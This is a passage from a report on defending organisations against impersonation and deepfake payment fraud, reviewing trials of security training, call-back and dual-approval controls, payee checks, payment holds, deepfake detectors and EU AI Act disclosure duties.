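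High reporting rates in a mass email test are less reassuring about a staged fraud against one accountant, because nobody else receives the message to report it. The outcome to record in that case is whether the accountant told anyone outside the staged group before authorising the payment, and how long she took to tell them.

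## Whether training reduces susceptibility

Warning employees about a particular trick seems to help if someone tries it on them soon afterwards. Most companies instead buy general lessons about phishing that staff have to remember for months, and the largest trials have found that these prevent few clicks. Hardly anyone has tested whether training helps against something like the alleged $129 million scheme, in which the target would have had to doubt both a chief executive and a lawyer.

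### Office keys and a telephone call

In the Dutch office-key experiment described earlier, strangers asked 118 employees for their keys. The researchers had given about half of them, chosen at random, information on how social engineering works and how to respond to it. Of the informed employees, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. These rates correspond to 20 of 54 people and 40 of 64, so the true reduction was probably between 8 and 43 percentage points. That is a good result for an inexpensive measure, though more than a third of the informed employees still complied.

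In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016) tested how long this kind of protection lasts. Four students phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente, told them their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download a program to fix it. The callers added a consensus cue by saying they had already helped three other people that morning. One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

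| What the employee remembered receiving | Installed the program |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Leaflet and card holder, one week before | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Leaflet and card holder, two weeks before | 6 of 11 (55%) |

Bullée and colleagues concluded that the campaign worked only in the short term. But the 9% compliance rate represents one person out of eleven, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 41%. If one more person in that group had complied, the difference from the uninformed employees would no longer have been statistically significant. The difference already falls just short of the usual threshold for significance under an exact test, which suits groups this small better than the paper's test.

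The grouping is also a problem. The researchers randomly chose which departments got the leaflet, but then counted anyone who couldn't remember it as uninformed. Since they had planned three groups of similar size, perhaps ten of the 26 "uninformed" employees had received it. People who remember a security leaflet may already be more careful, which would make the leaflet look more effective than it was. This bias can't explain why the two-week group did so badly, but chance could, because the group had only eleven people.

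Losing all protection between the first week and the second would be unusually fast. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes rose after training and fell back within four or five months, and another in which the gain was gone after one month. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of the Dutch experiments, advises organisations to repeat training but vary it, because repeating the same message can be counterproductive.

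The protection seems to fade, though nobody knows how quickly. A finance department that hears about a new fraud should therefore warn its staff the same day rather than wait for the annual course. In the experiment with AI callers, the warnings that reduced disclosure came just before the calls.

### Large trials of phishing training

Most of the large trials tested embedded training, in which an employee who falls for a simulated email immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. In a 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues showed such a page to only half of the 14,733 employees when they fell for an email. Each half received about 59,000 simulated emails. The trained half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, and the untrained half took 2,155, so the training seems to have made people more susceptible. These totals include each employee's first mistake, made before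 seeing the page, so the page's effect on later mistakes may have been larger than the totals suggest.

False reassurance is a possible explanation. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company's software had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. Employees could also choose whether to read the page, so the trial did not test compulsory training.

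In the same trial, warnings at the top of suspicious emails cut dangerous actions by about two thirds. The company put the warnings only on its own simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Even so, the reduction was much larger than any in the training trials.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to find out which part of embedded training does the work. They sent three simulated emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some of those who entered their details saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, which told them that they had failed a test and would have to take training if they failed again. A control group heard nothing. The table covers only people who fell for at least one email:

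| What followed a failure | People who failed at least once | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Training helped this time, but most of the benefit comes from the last column, where the counts are about ten people and one. The warning email, which didn't teach anyone how to spot phishing, did at least as well as the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a periodic reminder of the threat, and that its content adds little. In interviews, even employees who had failed two or three tests said they learned nothing new from the content.

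The email may also have worked because it went to the employee's manager as well, and some people may have wanted to avoid a second one. The experiment didn't test this separately from the effect of being reminded. Sending the training the next day worked about as well as showing it at once, and promising a box of chocolates for reporting phishing made no difference to how people did in the tests. None of the three test emails imitated a real manager or colleague, so the results may not carry over to fraud by impersonation.

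Ho and colleagues' trial at UC San Diego Health followed 19,789 employees for eight months. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw one of four training pages or, in the control group, an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. With so many people, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between emails. When the email was about a login account problem, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1% of the trained groups. When it was about vacation policy, 31% of the control group clicked, as did 30% to 32% of each trained group.

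All employees also had to take an annual course, largely about social engineering. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. The hospital had not assigned these dates at random, but they depended mostly on when a person was hired, which seems unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

In the same trial, over half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Ten seconds is enough to remind people that fraud exists and that their employer is testing for it, but too little to teach them much else. This makes it more plausible that training works mainly as a reminder.

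In one encouraging result from Ho and colleagues, employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than colleagues who left it unfinished. Those who completed it chose to do so, so they may already have been more careful. However, Ho and colleagues point out that employees who chose to finish a page of ordinary text did no better than those who closed it.

That argument is reasonable but not decisive. Finishing the text page took one click, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question, which employees did in only 16% to 24% of sessions. Those who finished the exercise may well have been more conscientious to begin with. Settling the question would take a trial in which nearly everyone finishes.

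In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested lessons that people had to complete in advance, whether or not they had ever clicked on a phishing email. They randomly assigned employees of an American financial technology company to watch videos, to watch the videos and then practise on sample emails, or to receive no training until the study was over. Each person received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained.

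The title is stronger than the evidence. Regulations required the company to train nearly everyone, so only 462 of the 12,511 employees were in the untrained group. With a group that small, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 3.5. That range includes a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

Training also seemed to work better against hard lures than easy ones, by nine or ten percentage points. This difference would matter a lot if it were real, because competent fraudsters send hard lures. But Rozema and Davis treat it only as a possibility, and if the company spread its lures evenly, only about 170 untrained employees received a hard one.

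The instructions on a training page may matter more than the amount of explanation. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyses the logs of 17 campaigns at an American university, where everyone who clicked saw a training page. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, after allowing for some people clicking more than others. That increase largely disappeared when the page included a request to report suspicious emails, or identified the emotion or mental shortcut the email had exploited. Pages that marked up the email's suspicious features made the increase slightly larger. Each campaign had a different email and page, so other differences between the campaigns may explain some of these results.

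Focusing training on the employees who click most often does not seem to solve the problem either. Ho and colleagues cite a study of an American healthcare organisation that gave intensive compulsory training to people who had failed at least five simulations. They still failed more often than everyone else. Most people are at some risk, since 56% of the staff at UC San Diego Health clicked at least once in eight months, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

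### Why smaller studies find larger effects

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar predictors of behaviour by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. It improved behaviour itself by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, with a plausible range from slightly harmful (−0.09) to very helpful (0.80). Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that "we have become extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour", but not the behaviour that keeps people secure.

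Even the average effect on behaviour, 0.36, is far larger than the effects in the large trials. It would cut a click rate of 10% to about 5.5%. The reduction at UC San Diego Health corresponds to an effect of about 0.06.

Attention explains part of the gap. In one laboratory study that Ho and colleagues describe, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training, while most of the hospital's employees spent a few seconds. Many studies also measure knowledge immediately after training. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a pilot in which 36 students had 30 minutes of training and 15 students had none, after which all of them answered 25 multiple-choice questions. A quiz like this can show that people learned something, but the students knew the subject was phishing and had nothing else to do, unlike a busy clerk at the end of a quarter.

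Small studies also reach statistical significance only when the apparent effect is large, and journals prefer significant results. With the group sizes in the Dutch telephone experiment, the leaflet's effect would have been significant only if compliance fell to one person in eleven or fewer. In Rozema and Davis's trial, an early result shrank in the full sample. Their 2025 poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, reported that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% in a sample of about 4,000 people. In the full sample of 12,511 people, 9.9% of those given interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the untrained group, and the difference could be due to chance.

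Some favourable results come from comparing the same people before and after training. According to *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, continuous training at 20 organisations with 1,300 employees halved the success rate of simulated attacks within six months. The baseline was a round of emails in January, before the training began, and nobody received the same email twice. Some of the fall could have come from differences between the emails or from employees getting used to monthly tests.

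Still, differences in the training may explain part of the gap between small and large studies. The Dutch campaigns went to everyone in the chosen groups and dealt with requests made in person or by phone. Embedded training goes only to people who click, typically about 10% of those who received a given email at UC San Diego Health. So the big email trials don't refute the office-key result. Testing it would require repeating that experiment with thousands of employees, which nobody seems to have done.

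### Practising how to ask for help

Most training teaches people to recognise a fake. Against a staged group, it would probably be more useful for employees to practise talking to somebody outside the group.

In a University of Luxembourg dissertation, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Improve Security and Privacy Intervention Design*, Chen (2025) compared two kinds of phishing training in a study of 105 employees. A third discussed phishing in groups, a third took part in role-play and a third had no training. All received three simulated phishing emails at work. Both trained groups reported more of these emails than the untrained group, but only the role-play group became significantly more willing than the untrained group to seek support.

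Reporting an email is an action, so that result is stronger evidence than a quiz score. Willingness to seek support is only a stated intention, and the Dutch survey showed how badly people predict their own behaviour. Each group had only 35 people, so all the results need replicating. The training dealt with phishing emails, where asking for help is easy. It is much harder when someone posing as the chief executive has sworn the employee to secrecy. A company could include a demand for secrecy in the role-play and have the employee practise telling a real colleague anyway.

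*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) tested role-play with older adults, who each took one of the three roles in the title in a simulated online fraud. Those who played the target or the helper became better than a control group at recognising signs of fraud, and the helpers also outperformed the observers. Their confidence in their own ability did not rise significantly, which may be a good thing. Playing the helper would be good practice for office workers, because they need to know what to do when a worried colleague consults them. The study did not test whether anyone resisted a real attempt.

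The case for practice at spotting deepfakes is weaker. In the experiments described earlier, it made people only slightly better at recognising fake voices, or no better at all. Nobody seems to have measured whether such practice leads people to refuse more fraudulent requests. It might even do harm if employees who passed a course became too confident that they could recognise a fake voice.

A demonstration may be more useful than practice at spotting fakes. An employee who has heard a good clone of her chief executive's voice will be less inclined to treat that voice as proof of identity. The exercise should then have her hang up and call a number she already has, whether or not the voice convinced her, because that habit will still work when clones improve.

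### Inoculation against manipulation

Inoculation means showing people a weakened form of a manipulative message and explaining how it works, so that they can resist real ones. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s, and researchers have since used it in games and short videos about misinformation. These generally make people better at recognising manipulation techniques, but the effect fades without reminders. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from people growing more suspicious of all messages, including true ones, which in an accounts department would delay many genuine payments.

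Brad Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tested training on authority cues in 2002. They taught students to distinguish advertisements featuring real experts from those featuring impostors, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. Explaining the difference did little to reduce the impostors' influence. The training worked better when the researchers first showed the students that they had just been fooled by an impostor. People seem to pay more attention to such lessons once they realise that they can be fooled too.

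Simulated attacks in embedded training have small effects, although this finding suggests they should work, since failing one is a fairly convincing demonstration that a person can be fooled. Perhaps too many employees close the training page before they understand what happened, or mistake it for a sign that the company has protected them. The students were also only rating advertisements, which is very different from defying an employer.

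Direct evidence on inoculation against social engineering is limited. Members of the Dutch armed forces who played a game based on inoculation did not become measurably more resistant to attacks.

### Learning to challenge a superior

Excessive deference was a problem for airlines long before voice cloning existed. In 1978 a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was occupied with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not press the point hard enough. Airlines later developed crew resource management, which teaches junior crew to state concerns plainly and captains to invite them.

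Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better in simulators, but the reviewers could not establish that it had made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that a real improvement would be very hard to detect.

The results in medicine are mixed. In a 2009 study by May Pian-Smith and colleagues, trainee anaesthetists challenged senior doctors more often in a simulation after instructors taught them to raise a concern at least twice. Some of that improvement may have come from having done a simulation before. In a randomised experiment that Daniel Raemer and colleagues reported in 2016, a workshop on speaking up made no clear difference to whether practising anaesthetists challenged a colleague's bad decision.

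Fraud also differs from flying because the person giving the order is working against the employee, whereas a captain and co-pilot both want the aircraft to land safely. A fraudster who is questioned over the phone will have an answer ready, like the one prosecutors say they found in the handwritten script. Training employees to speak up to whoever is giving the order could therefore backfire. It gives the fraudster another chance to reassure them, so they should take their concerns to someone else.

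It makes more sense to copy the training of captains and teach senior staff to expect call-backs and respond well to them. Hofling's nurses expected doctors to be annoyed at being checked, but an employee who has seen the finance director thank somebody for checking has less reason to fear annoying him. No trial seems to have tested whether training executives this way makes their staff more likely to check. Such a trial would be a better use of research money than another quiz study.

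### How much training is worth

The value of a small reduction in susceptibility depends on how many people the attacker can approach. Suppose 10% of employees would click without training, and training lowers this by 1.7 percentage points, as it did at UC San Diego Health. If an attacker emails 50 people and needs only one click, the chance that at least one person clicks falls from 99.5% to 98.7%, so the training gives little protection.

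If a fraudster targets one accountant, the same proportional reduction would prevent about one loss in six. When losses run into millions, that would pay for a lot of training. But this assumes that training on phishing emails also reduces compliance with fraudulent payment requests, which nobody has shown.

The better case for training is that it teaches employees the procedures they are supposed to follow. They need to know how to report a suspicious message, whom to call about a payment, and that nobody will punish them for delaying one. In the office and hospital experiments, compliance depended a good deal on whether people knew what was normal and whom they could ask. Rank and Jacobson's nurses, who knew the drug and could consult colleagues, mostly refused to give the overdose.

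Some evidence suggests that organisations can encourage reporting. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues found that employees who were told they had correctly reported a phishing email later reported more, and that reporting did not decline over time. Chen also found more reporting after training, but Rozema and Davis found no significant increase in a much larger sample. The effect may therefore depend on what the training asks people to do.

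Ho and colleagues also cite a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. This is only a correlation, and organisations that train more are probably more careful in other ways too.

The main objections to training are that it takes time and can create false confidence. An hour a year for 5,000 employees takes up roughly the working time of three full-time staff, who could instead spend it calling back to confirm large payments. A board told that 98% of staff have completed the course may also conclude that the company's payments are safe, but completion rates are no evidence of that. Many organisations can't drop training because regulations require it, but they can keep it short and spend most of it on their own procedures.

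### What a buyer should ask to see

Companies that sell training often advertise large falls in click rates. Before paying for a course, a buyer should ask for:

- **A randomly chosen untrained group that received the same lures.** Otherwise the fall may only mean that the later emails were easier to spot.
- **Results for everyone who was supposed to take the course.** People who finish voluntarily may have been more careful all along.
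- **Actual rates as well as percentage changes.** An increase of 37% in reporting could mean a rise from 9% to about 12%.
- **A test at least three months later, without a warning just beforehand.** Results from the same afternoon show very little about the rest of the year.
- **An outcome close to the loss.** For payment fraud, this means whether staff confirmed the request on a number they already held, and whether they did so before preparing the payment.
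- **The number of genuine requests that trained staff delayed.** A course can make people reject more frauds simply by making them reject more of everything.

Few sellers will have all of this evidence, partly because hardly anyone has run such tests on payment fraud. A large company can produce some of it itself by training a random half of its teams now and the rest in six months. A small company can't learn much that way and should judge a course by its content. The course should have employees practise the company's own call-back procedure, with the real number to dial, the name of the person who can hold a payment, and a polite way to get off the phone. An off-the-shelf video is unlikely to include any of these.

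## Which procedures and identity checks stop a deceived employee from causing a loss

Training still leaves many employees open to a good deception, so an organisation needs controls that work even when the person making the payment believes the request is genuine. Hardly anyone has tested such controls in experiments, and the case for them rests mostly on how the frauds work, individual incidents and loss statistics.

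### Official loss figures

The FBI classes most of these frauds as business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive, a supplier or another business contact, often from a hacked email account, to redirect money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 such complaints and losses of $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint.

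Only 135 of those complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, mentioned AI. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, analysts counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person complaining mentioned AI, so the true number is almost certainly higher. Some victims never learn that a voice was cloned. Even so, a company that prepared only for deepfakes would probably miss most of the fraud it faces, while controls that don't depend on recognising AI cover fraud with or without it.

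British banks report much smaller sums. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, puts losses to "CEO fraud" at £5.6 million across 197 cases in 2025, down from £11.9 million in 2024. Invoice and mandate fraud, in which a criminal diverts a payment meant for a genuine payee, cost £41.3 million in 2025.

UK Finance attributes the fall to the industry's spending on prevention and customer education, but it has no comparison group, and with 197 cases one large fraud could reverse the trend. The British technology company in the alleged $129 million scheme lost $11.6 million, more than the British total for CEO fraud in 2025. That loss may belong to another year or category, or it may be missing from the statistics.

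Companies also recover little. Victims of CEO fraud got back 20% of their losses, compared with 80% for people deceived by someone posing as the police or their bank. Britain's compulsory reimbursement rules probably explain much of the difference. They cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, for domestic payments of up to £85,000, so a larger company usually bears the loss.

Neither set of figures can show how well a particular control works. UK Finance leaves out failed attempts, and few companies would file a complaint about a payment their own staff had stopped.

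### Call-back verification

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, advised banks in 2016 to check suspicious emailed payment instructions through several means of communication, or by contacting other people authorised to make the payment. Call-back verification turns that advice into a routine:

1. The employee ends the call, or leaves the message unanswered.
2. She finds a number in a staff directory or supplier file that predates the request. A number that somebody changed last week doesn't count.
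3. She calls the person in whose name the request began, and asks that person to state the payee and the amount. If she reads them out herself, a distracted executive may just agree.
4. She records whom she called, on which number and when, where the second approver can see it.
5. If nobody answers, the payment waits.

Calling the real person on their own phone number defeats a cloned voice, a fake video meeting, a false caller ID and a hacked mailbox, because none of them changes who answers that number. Its advantage over listening for flaws is that better cloning doesn't weaken it.

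An attacker can instead try to take over the victim's phone number with a SIM swap, by persuading the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million, so they are rare compared with business email compromise. They could become more common if every company started calling back to verify payment requests. For its largest payments, a company can require a conversation in person or a call to a second number.

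A verification call also fails if it goes to the wrong person, as happened in the Fideuram case. The employee has to call the person who supposedly made the original request, no matter how many genuine people have since passed it on.

The most likely failure is that nobody makes the verification call. An employee who has just spent half an hour on video with the finance director may feel she has already checked. The rule should therefore state that no incoming call or meeting counts as verification, however many people attend.

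No published trial seems to have measured how many fraudulent payments call-backs prevent. Support for call-backs comes from official advice, from cases such as Arup, where contact with head office exposed the fraud, and from the simple way they work. That mechanism is convincing enough to justify using them without waiting for a trial.

A call-back is also cheap, at about $8 if it takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $50 an hour. Preventing one average American loss in every 15,000 calls would cover the expense. Delay and irritation are a bigger drawback, so most companies will want to limit call-backs to new payees, changed bank details and unusual requests.

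### Dual authorisation and shared mistakes

How much dual authorisation helps depends on whether the same lie can fool the second approver. Suppose a fraud deceives 40% of the employees it targets, and a second approver who checks the payment independently misses 10% of those cases. Then 4% of attempts succeed (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04).

Now suppose the first employee brings the second approver into the same fake video call, and he misses 70% of the frauds that reach him. The share of frauds that succeed rises to 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%, seven times the earlier rate, even though two people still sign every payment.

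| Second approver | Attempts that succeed | Chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 99% |
| Checks separately | 4% | 34% |
| Joins the fake call half the time | 16% | 83% |
| Always joins the fake call | 28% | 96% |

These figures are invented, and the last column assumes that the ten attempts are independent. Nobody has measured how often second approvers miss a staged fraud. But the arithmetic shows why an auditor who only counts signatures learns very little about how well second approval works.

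The second check needs both a different channel and different information, because either alone can fail. If the approver phones his deceived colleague on her usual number to ask whether the payment is genuine, he reaches the right person, but she can only repeat what the fraudsters told her. If he instead asks the supposed lawyer for the contract, the fraudsters will send a forgery. He should find for himself a record that existed before the request, such as a purchase order, a board minute or the supplier's old bank details.

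The payment system should enforce the rule by requiring logins from two people before it releases money. A rota or the system should choose the approver, since a deceived employee may pick someone who already "knows about the deal". Limits should apply to the combined total of payments to the same new account or to related ones. Arup's money left in 15 transfers, and a fraudster who learns that payments above a certain sum need a second signature can ask for several smaller ones.

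Requiring two signatures on a payment can make each signer less careful. An approver with 80 payments to release before lunch may assume that his colleague has checked them. A company can lower that risk by sending fewer payments for full review and requiring the approver to note what he looked at. In a firm with only one finance employee, the owner or an outside accountant can be the second signer.

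The back office that stopped the New York transfer is the best public example of a later check working, though it may have stopped the transfer by luck rather than by following a rule.

### Checking the name on the account

Britain's largest banks introduced Confirmation of Payee in 2020. Before a payment goes out, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name entered matches the name on the account. The payer then sees a match, a close match, no match, or a message that the name couldn't be checked, and can usually make the payment whatever the result.

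Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, free of charge for ordinary and instant transfers in euros. Businesses can opt out when they submit payments in batches, but they may then lose the check on payments that nobody reviews individually.

The check works best against a changed account number. If a criminal emails an accounts clerk to say that Smith Engineering has moved banks, and the new account belongs to someone else, the names won't match. The check is much less effective against a fake acquisition, because the fraudsters supply the payee's name as well as the number. They can name a company they control, and the bank will correctly report a match.

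UK Finance says only that the check and payment warnings "may help" to catch redirected payments earlier, including those in CEO fraud. Its figures fit a narrower benefit, in which the check catches substituted accounts but not accounts in a name the fraudster chose. Losses from invoice and mandate fraud fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and cases halved. Over the first two of those years, losses from CEO fraud rose from £4.8 million to £13.4 million, before falling again. This evidence is only observational, and banks made many other changes over the same period.

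It is too early to judge the European version. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) covers 2025, when the check operated for less than three months.

Neither scheme helps with a transfer to Hong Kong or China, where most of Fideuram's money went. In Britain, customers were deceived into making 12,312 international payments in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. Most of these probably came from investment and other consumer frauds, but a company should still assume that no bank has checked that the payee's name matches a new foreign account.

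### Holding the payment

A holding period delays a payment to a new or changed account, for example until the next working day. The fraudster no longer controls the pace, so a rushed employee has time to think and others have time to notice a problem. Any conversation the employee has during the delay could also expose a lie about a secret deal.

A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the payment. An employee who has promised secrecy may wait a day and then release the money. During the hold, the system should therefore alert someone who had no part in preparing the payment, who can make the call-back instead of the deceived employee.

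The hold has to cover the first payment, because CEO fraud averaged only 1.3 payments per case in the British figures for 2025. A company that waits for a suspicious pattern of transfers will usually act too late.

Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to hold a payment until the fourth working day after the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In the euro area, an instant transfer arrives within ten seconds, but customers can ask their bank to set a lower limit on such transfers, and a finance department that rarely uses instant transfers should do so.

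Some evidence suggests that an outsider can stop a payment the customer wants to make. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect fraud call the police. UK Finance reports 12,034 such calls in 2025 and £58.8 million of fraud prevented. In one case, staff suspected fraud when two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to the bank for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. The £58.8 million is the scheme's own estimate, however, and it covers people at a bank counter, not companies paying online.

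Once the money has gone, speed matters most. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds. In 2025 it acted in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion taken, or 58%. The team had enough information to act in those cases, so most victims should expect a smaller share to be frozen. Frozen money also still has to be returned to the victim. The $679 million equals 22% of the year's losses to business email compromise, but some of it came from other crimes.

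A receiving bank that knows an account's history can catch a fraudulent payment even when nobody at the paying organisation doubts the request. In one of the team's cases, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account in April 2025. The FBI had asked for a freeze on the same account a month earlier, after a fraud on a home buyer in Missouri. The receiving bank therefore queried the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it.

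A company can prepare for a fraudulent payment by keeping the bank's fraud number and the police reporting address in its payment procedure. In one case, home buyers told their bank that $449,000 had been stolen, and their lawyers tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. The full sum was still in the receiving account when the FBI's request arrived.

### Secrecy, code words and protection for staff

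Companies can't forbid confidential requests, but they can limit confidentiality with a written rule. For example, employees might always be allowed to consult the head of legal affairs, the treasurer or a named deputy, despite any duty of secrecy, including a signed non-disclosure agreement. A demand to keep those people out of it is then enough reason for the employee to stop.

Insider trading law in Britain and the EU requires listed companies to keep lists of people who have inside information, which gives employees another way to check a request. An accounts clerk who is told about a secret takeover can ask the legal department whether the project exists and whether she is on its list. If someone mentions insider trading to keep her quiet, that is a reason to ask.

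The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* treats pressure to act quickly and quietly as a warning sign, and raises the question of whether the organisation normally works that way. That question helps only if real executives follow the organisation's usual practices.

Agreed questions and code words are quicker than a call-back but weaker. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to choose a secret word for confirming who is calling. A small executive team could do the same, but a word known to 300 employees would no longer be secret. The method requires the team to agree on the word in person, never write it in email or chat, and replace it after use. A question about a shared memory, like the one that exposed the Ferrari caller, avoids the risk of a leaked code word, but an attacker who has read someone's mailbox may know the answer.

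The main danger with a code word is that employees will use it in place of the other checks. A wrong answer should end the conversation, but even after a right answer, the employee should complete the other checks before releasing a payment. Apart from a few incidents such as Ferrari's, there is no evidence on how often code words work in companies.

None of these rules will help an employee who is afraid to follow them. The board and chief executive should sign a short statement that nobody will be penalised for delaying a payment to check it, even if the request was real and the delay cost the company money. The statement should name the executives it applies to, beginning with the signatories. It should also name someone to deal with any executive who is angry about a delay, so that this doesn't fall to a clerk.

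The case for such a statement is inferred from obedience studies and from the mixed results of training people to speak up. Nobody has compared companies that have one with companies that don't. The statement will be tested the first time a clerk delays a genuine payment and the chief executive misses a deadline. If he complains about her in front of colleagues, employees will have no reason to trust it afterwards.

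### Deepfake detectors and challenge tests

A deepfake detector is software that scores a recording or a live call for signs of AI generation. Developers train it on known fakes, so it tends to do worse on fakes from tools it wasn't trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested freely available detectors on material that circulated online in 2024, taken from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

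The performance measure was the chance that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine item, which is 50% for guessing. It was lower than on older test sets by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, enough to bring a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Voice and video generators and the detectors have all improved a great deal since 2024, so these exact figures are out of date, but unfamiliar fakes remain a problem.

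Synthetic voices are harder still to detect on live calls, because telephone networks compress the sound and remove detail that a detector might use, and the detector has to produce a result during the conversation. A detector also doesn't help when a real person with a script plays the lawyer, since there is no synthetic voice to detect.

Some organisations can still use a detector sensibly. If it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, it would raise about ten false alarms per 1,000 genuine calls, which a finance department could handle by calling back. An alarm is a reason for an extra check, but the absence of one should never count as confirmation that a call is genuine, although a busy employee is likely to read it that way.

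Software that recognises a particular customer's voice has a similar weakness, since a clone is made to match that voice. UK Finance calls such software effective in telephone banking, where fraud losses halved to £7.9 million in 2025. But it also says customers are using telephone banking less, and its figures don't separate the two causes of the fall.

A challenge test asks the caller to do something that cloning software handles badly, such as whispering or humming. *PITCH* (Mittal and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 such tasks with 100 speakers and several voice-cloning systems. On a difficult set of recordings, people judged 72.6% correctly and detection software 87.7%. People helped by the software judged 84.5% correctly, which was better than people alone but slightly worse than the software alone.

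Those results are good for audio made with the tools of the time, but each task works only until developers fix the weakness it exposes. FinCEN warned in 2024 that criminals may be able to generate answers to live identity checks, though the answers may contain inconsistencies. Most junior accountants also won't ask the chief executive to perform a task such as humming. Offering to call straight back is easier, and the call gives better evidence.

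### Signed media and authenticated accounts

Authentication lets a genuine sender prove who they are, whereas a detector looks for signs that something is fake. With signed media, a camera, program or publisher attaches a digital signature to a file. The signature depends on a secret key and on the file's contents, so software can check which key signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since.

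Digital signatures suit official statements. A company could sign every video message from its chief executive, and staff could treat an unsigned one with suspicion. Signatures do little for payment requests, because most of these arrive as calls and chat messages that don't carry them. Many websites and apps also strip the signature from a file, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery. A valid signature only identifies the signer and can't show that what the person says is true.

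Authenticated meeting accounts are more useful against a staged call. Staff must join internal meetings through their work login, and the meeting software marks everyone else as external. A rule against discussing payments in meetings set up from outside the company would have applied to the attempt on WPP.

A display name doesn't establish who sent a message, because anyone can type one. The account behind it is better evidence, but only if its login is secure. Physical security keys and similar methods are much harder to phish than passwords because they work only with the genuine website. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring such keys in early 2017. That record is impressive, although Google reported it itself and there was no comparison group.

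Attackers can bypass a strong login by calling the IT help desk, posing as an executive who has lost her key, and asking for a new one, so the help desk needs call-back verification as much as the finance department does. Outside lawyers and bankers are labelled "external" in genuine meetings too, so the label doesn't distinguish a real adviser from the false one in the alleged $129 million scheme.

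For large payments, a company can require an executive to log in to the payment system with her own key and approve the payee and amount shown there. If the clerk cannot pay without that approval, a caller who looks or sounds exactly like the executive gains nothing by asking the clerk to pay. This does not protect the company if the executive herself is deceived.

### What EU disclosure law adds

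Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out when people must be told that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment the EU adopted that summer, delayed only part of them. Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That extension has ended, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on the day.

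All the main duties now apply. Companies that supply AI systems must design them to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, sound, images and video in a form that software can read. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, and some AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes that the rules determine how AI agents, as well as chatbots, identify themselves.

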